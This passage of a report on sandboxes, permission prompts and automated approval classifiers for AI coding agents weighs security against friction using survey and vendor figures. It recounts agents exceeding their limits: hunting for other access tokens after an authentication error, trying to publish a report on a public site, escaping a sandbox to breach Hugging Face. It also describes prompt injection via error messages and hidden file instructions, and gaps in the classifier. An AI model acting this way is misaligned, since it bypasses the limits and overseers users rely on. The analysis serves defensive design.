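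The timing of a check matters as well. Cursor's cloud agents briefly saw files from the wrong branch at the start of a session, so an early check could have reported a problem that didn't exist. With destructive operations, the check has to come before any step that can't be undone. An agent moving files to a new folder can copy them, compare the copies with the originals, and only then delete the originals. In the Gemini CLI incident, the agent would have found the missing folder during the comparison, while all the files were still in place.

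Automatic checks can miss faults they were not set up to detect. Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor learned its expected properties from earlier tool results and public specifications. Its detection rate fell to 46% on faults outside those properties.

### Costs in time, tokens and false alarms

Better error messages can add almost nothing to an agent's token use. In Xu and Wu's tests with an expired login, naming the login tool in the message reduced the average run from 14,860 tokens to 13,643, because the agent needed fewer calls. In their rate-limit tests, naming the call to repeat raised the average from 3,098 tokens to 5,409, mainly because agents continued the task instead of giving up.

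Checking an agent's work with a second model costs more than comparing two hashes. The Monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps, and the Monitor used a stronger model than any of the agents. Comparing hashes takes no model calls, so a harness could do it after every write and use the second model only for important answers.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a check seems accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 write in 100 fails silently, and a check catches 90% of the failures but also flags 2% of the good writes. In 1,000 writes, it would catch 9 of the 10 failures and flag about 20 good writes, so roughly two alarms in three would be false. If it flagged only 0.1% of good writes, there would be about 1 false alarm for every 9 real ones. An exact comparison, such as a hash check, should come closer to that lower rate than a model's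 judgment would, though it would still raise a false alarm when a code formatter tidies a file after a save.

False alarms can also do damage. The recompute check sometimes misinterpreted the task, such as a request for a total converted to another unit, and flagged a correct answer as wrong. Wrong advice to retry is even riskier when the operation changes something. If `gh pr create` times out after GitHub has created the pull request, a second attempt could create a duplicate or fail with a confusing error. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend automatic retry advice only for reads and operations that are safe to repeat. For anything else, the agent should first check whether the original attempt worked.

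Their method also carries a security risk, which they did not test. It copies the tool's error text into a user message, and models tend to give user messages more authority than tool results. An attacker who controls a package or a website could put instructions in an error message, and they would reach the model as if the user had written them. A harness can reduce this risk by writing its own denial message and leaving the command's original output in the tool result.

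## How much does the friction cost, and how do users respond?

How much a sandbox hurts usability depends on what the user would do without it. The usual alternative is to approve each action before it runs. That interrupts the work, and many users stop reading the prompts carefully.

### Approving each action

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but needed approval for writes, shell commands and network access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and that users gave each prompt less attention the more prompts they saw. By August 2026, users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so users could approve that many without being careless.

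The same article reports an experiment that provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check.

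*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were judging themselves. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

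### What the 84% and 40% figures measure

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The article doesn't give the number of users or sessions, the period, or how Anthropic made the comparison.

Cursor reported a smaller effect in February 2026. According to Haugland, sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, which saves users "hours of manual review and approval". Cursor doesn't explain its method either. If users could choose whether to turn the sandbox on, the two groups may have worked on different kinds of projects.

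The figures can't show which company has the better sandbox, because the products prompt users for different things. If both started from 50 interruptions, an 84% reduction would leave 8 and a 40% reduction would leave 30, but nobody outside the companies knows the real starting points.

Sandboxes probably reduce interruptions, but neither company's figure covers finished tasks or silent failures. A commit that skips hidden Git hooks produces no prompt, so it looks like an improvement when only prompts are counted. An agent that gives up early can also produce fewer prompts than one that asks for the access it needs and finishes the task.

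Cursor also compared agents with and without the sandbox on its internal benchmark, but published no scores.

### Costs that prompt counts leave out

| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Setup | Recreating shell settings, tools and logins inside a virtual machine |
| Upkeep of allowlists | Adding a host each time a new package needs one |
| Diagnosis | Finding out that a "missing" private key is really a blocked socket |
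| Repeated model calls | The agent reruns a command that the sandbox will always refuse |
| Work by hand | The user installs a Python version or runs the container tests in a terminal |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 33 current and former sandbox users about their difficulties. Eight had trouble with ports, local servers or networking, eight had to set everything up from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. These counts are only a rough guide to what bothers users, because Prasakis ran the survey informally to guide the design of his own sandbox, and most of the answers came from a list he had written.

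A sandbox can also cause the whole product to fail. Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, entirely inside a virtual machine. If the machine didn't start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent out and left only code execution inside, so the agent could respond and help the user fix the problem even when the machine didn't start.

If a developer gets 50 prompts a day and spends five seconds on each, an 84% reduction removes 42 prompts and saves three and a half minutes a day. One misleading error that takes 35 minutes to diagnose offsets ten days of that saving.

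The same sandbox can be a nuisance for a developer who watches the agent and a large help for one who leaves it running. As an illustration, if the developer is away for four of the 42 prompts and each would have kept the agent waiting for 15 minutes, removing them saves an hour a day.

### What tighter resource limits do to task success

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how limits on memory and processor use affect whether agents finish tasks. The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a terminal. The benchmark specifies a recommended amount of memory and processor capacity for each task.

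Anthropic's test system had treated those recommendations as hard limits and killed any container that exceeded them, even for a moment. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The article gives these results for three of the settings:

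| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the limits had no effect. The 6-point gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the difference at three times the recommended amount.

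Up to that point, fewer containers crashed but success hardly changed, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits completely cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised success by almost 4 points. Fewer crashes can't account for all of that gain. The extra resources also let the agent use memory-intensive methods, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

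Tight memory limits affected some models more than others on a task that required fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models began by installing several large Python packages, and the container ran out of memory during the installation, before they had written any of their solution. Others wrote the calculations themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

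The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which tests agents on software issues. Anthropic used 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and raised the memory to as much as five times the starting amount. The success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with the most memory than with the least.

The experiment varied only the resources, so these results don't measure how much file or network limits hurt performance. Running out of memory ends the whole run, whereas an agent can carry on after a sandbox denial. More memory also doesn't unblock a host, so the 6-point gain can't be used to estimate the loss from a domain allowlist.

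The experiment suggests that counting denials would be a poor way to measure the harm this friction does. Some denials will affect runs that would have failed anyway. Others will lead the agent to use a worse method, but the log will show only one refused request.

A proper test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without a particular limit. *Aletheia* (2026) uses nearly this design. It runs a coding task in a full sandbox, then in sandboxes with individual permissions removed, to find which permissions requested in a repository's rules are unnecessary. The same comparison could show how much each limit reduces task completion. Benchmark makers already do something similar for resources. Terminal-Bench, for example, used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0.

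### How many users avoid or loosen the limits?

In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Figures on sandboxes are much rarer.

Of the 68 agent users in Prasakis's survey, 26 (38.2%) used a sandbox, 7 (10.3%) had stopped using one, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one. Six of the seven who had stopped said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. But friction explains only a minority of the non-use. Of those who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of any good options, and 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult.

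Prasakis recruited people through his own contacts, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He thinks real adoption is probably well below 38%. But the survey may also have missed some sandbox users, since seven of the people who said they had "never used" a sandbox also said the one built into their agent was enough.

In February 2026, a third of requests on the platforms that support Cursor's sandbox ran inside it, according to Haugland. Cursor had only just finished a gradual rollout, so some of the other two-thirds may have come from users who never had the sandbox on, rather than from users who had turned it off.

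Anthropic has published more detailed data about Claude Code, but it concerns permission prompts:

- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic gives 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.
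- 62% of users had either turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

Turning off prompts doesn't necessarily turn off a sandbox. Docker's *YOLO Mode* lists a separate option in Codex for turning off both. Some of the Claude Code sessions without prompts may have run in a container. We therefore can't tell from the data how many people gave an agent free access to their own computer.

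Except for Prasakis's seven former users, these figures don't show how often people turn off a sandbox they have tried or widen its limits. They also don't show what happened just before someone loosened a rule. This matters because a user who allows all Python commands after a misleading error has a different problem from one who is tired of approving test runs.

Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works, so fewer prompts don't always mean less supervision. Experienced users seem to watch for signs that the agent is going wrong instead of checking each step. This works only if the signs are visible, which they often aren't after a silent failure.

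### Five responses to a blocked task

The table returns to the earlier example in which an agent can't install Cypress because two download hosts are missing from the allowlist.

| Response | What happens | Failures that remain | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow exception | The user allows the two hosts | Silent failures; the next missing host | The agent can use any service on those hosts |
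| Approval at the moment of denial | The agent asks about each host as it comes up | Silent failures; delays when the user is away | The user may approve a harmful request |
| Running the command outside the sandbox | The installation runs with the user's full access | Failures in commands that stay inside | All sandbox limits on the command and its scripts |
| Automated approval | A classifier decides whether to allow the action | Wrong refusals; failures from any limits still in force | The classifier may allow a harmful action |
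| Disposable machine | The agent installs what it wants in a virtual machine with open network access | Problems with setup, ports and shared files | Anything shared with the machine is at risk |

A narrow exception works well when the user knows what is missing and the agent will need it again. For example, if the user allows the hosts needed for an installation, later installations from those hosts will work and all other hosts stay blocked. But users can't make an exception for something they haven't noticed, such as a hidden Git hook.

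Allowing a single host can also grant more access than the user expects. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the list of allowed hosts. Anthropic now describes an allowed domain as a grant of every function the agent can reach through it. It fixed this case with a second proxy that rejects requests made with someone else's key.

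Users have more information when they approve access at the moment of denial than when they write a rule in advance, because they can see which command needs access and why. They also seem to prefer being asked. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When participants could set rules beforehand, they mostly chose to have the agent ask. But during the simulated day, they explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

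A sandbox removes most approval prompts, which should make it easier for users to take the remaining ones seriously. But even early in their sessions, before they had seen many prompts, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. If a user won't let uv write to its protected directory, for example, the refusal leaves it unclear whether the agent is allowed to install Python somewhere else or should stop. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach.

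Running a command outside the sandbox can fix failures that no narrower permission would, such as those of GitHub's `gh` tool on macOS. Doing this is safer with a familiar tool like `gh` than with an installer that runs scripts written by strangers.

The option to run commands outside the sandbox is also a weak point. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it. Anthropic warns that a planted instruction or a careless approval could lead that program to let a harmful command run outside. The original version of Cowork had no such program, which prevented an agent from persuading anyone to grant an exception but also prevented the user from granting one for a legitimate command.

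### Automated approval

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data.

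Even a low rate of false alarms will affect many long sessions. If each call has a 0.4% chance of a wrong refusal, independent of the others, the chance of at least one in 200 calls is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

More than half of such sessions would have a wrong refusal, though most would need only one retry. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a refusal of some kind. Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* also reports that work across several repositories no longer stalled while the agent waited for access to folders.

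In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But the teams that adopted it may already have been using agents more heavily, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the pull requests were correct.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with much less favourable results. Researchers ran auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 128 versions of four server-maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 risky actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (19.8%).

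Part of the difference comes from what each test counted. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, because auto mode allows some actions, such as edits inside the project, without running it. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the risky actions that reached it. The tasks deliberately varied how vague the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do, so the rate in ordinary work may be lower. BestHub's account is also second-hand, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Even so, the gap is large enough to make 17% a poor estimate for vague instructions on important systems.

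Automated approval doesn't solve the problem of agents building on results they never obtained. The classifier that approves actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results, to prevent an attacker or the agent from influencing its decision. Anthropic acknowledges that if an agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

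The sandbox's limits also apply to actions the classifier approves, so a download from an unlisted host still fails. Turning off the sandbox and relying on the classifier would prevent that failure but also remove the enforced limit. Anthropic describes auto mode as an additional protection inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

### Broad freedom in a disposable machine

In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison argues both for and against running agents without permission prompts. He gets "enormous value" from having as few restrictions as possible, but worries about the risks. A disposable machine offers much of that freedom because the agent can change system files and install packages without affecting the user's own machine. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment.

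Most of the remaining friction occurs between the machine and the user's computer. Prasakis tested five such sandboxes on a Mac for built-in support for 23 common actions. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel supported 19, and the other three supported 12. SideKernel is Prasakis's own product, and his test counted a feature as present even if it was awkward to use.

In all five, programs inside the sandbox received no notification when Prasakis edited a shared file on the Mac. Many development tools wait for such notifications before they rebuild a project, so they could silently keep running the old version, with the same result as the stale reads described earlier.

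A Linux virtual machine also can't run every task. SideKernel, for instance, is unsuitable for testing native Mac applications. Cursor chose Seatbelt over virtual machines for its Mac sandbox because virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

The virtual machine protects only what the user doesn't share with it. An agent can still delete anything in a shared project folder, and with open network access it can send the contents elsewhere. Isolation can also interfere with other security measures. Companies that tested Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but says this isn't equivalent to live monitoring.

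### The case for keeping limits

An enforced limit can still work when the user, the agent and the classifier all misjudge an action. This matters after a tool call fails, because agents sometimes try something riskier than the original step. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude couldn't upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another case, an agent got an authentication error and began searching the computer for other access tokens.

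Auto mode stopped the public upload. A network limit would also have stopped it, whatever the agent's reason, as long as the site wasn't on the allowlist. Limits on reading could have kept the agent from getting the tokens. But sandbox denials are failures too, and may lead an agent to try similar workarounds, which is one reason to pair limits with the clear denial messages described in the previous section.

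In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Prasakis, the agents exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape their sandbox and reach the internet. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. These were security tests, so developers can't use them to estimate how likely an ordinary coding task is to go wrong. But the incidents are good evidence for limiting what agents can reach and for checking that the limits work.

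Anthropic argues that the strength of a sandbox should depend on how well its users can judge what an agent is about to do. A developer can read a shell command and decide whether to allow it, but an office worker often can't, so Cowork relies on a virtual machine instead of asking about each command. Anthropic considers it a failure to create too much friction for experts or to place too much trust in everyone else. The experiment with paid testers weakens the argument for relying on experts, because the ability to understand a command gives little protection if people approve it without reading it.
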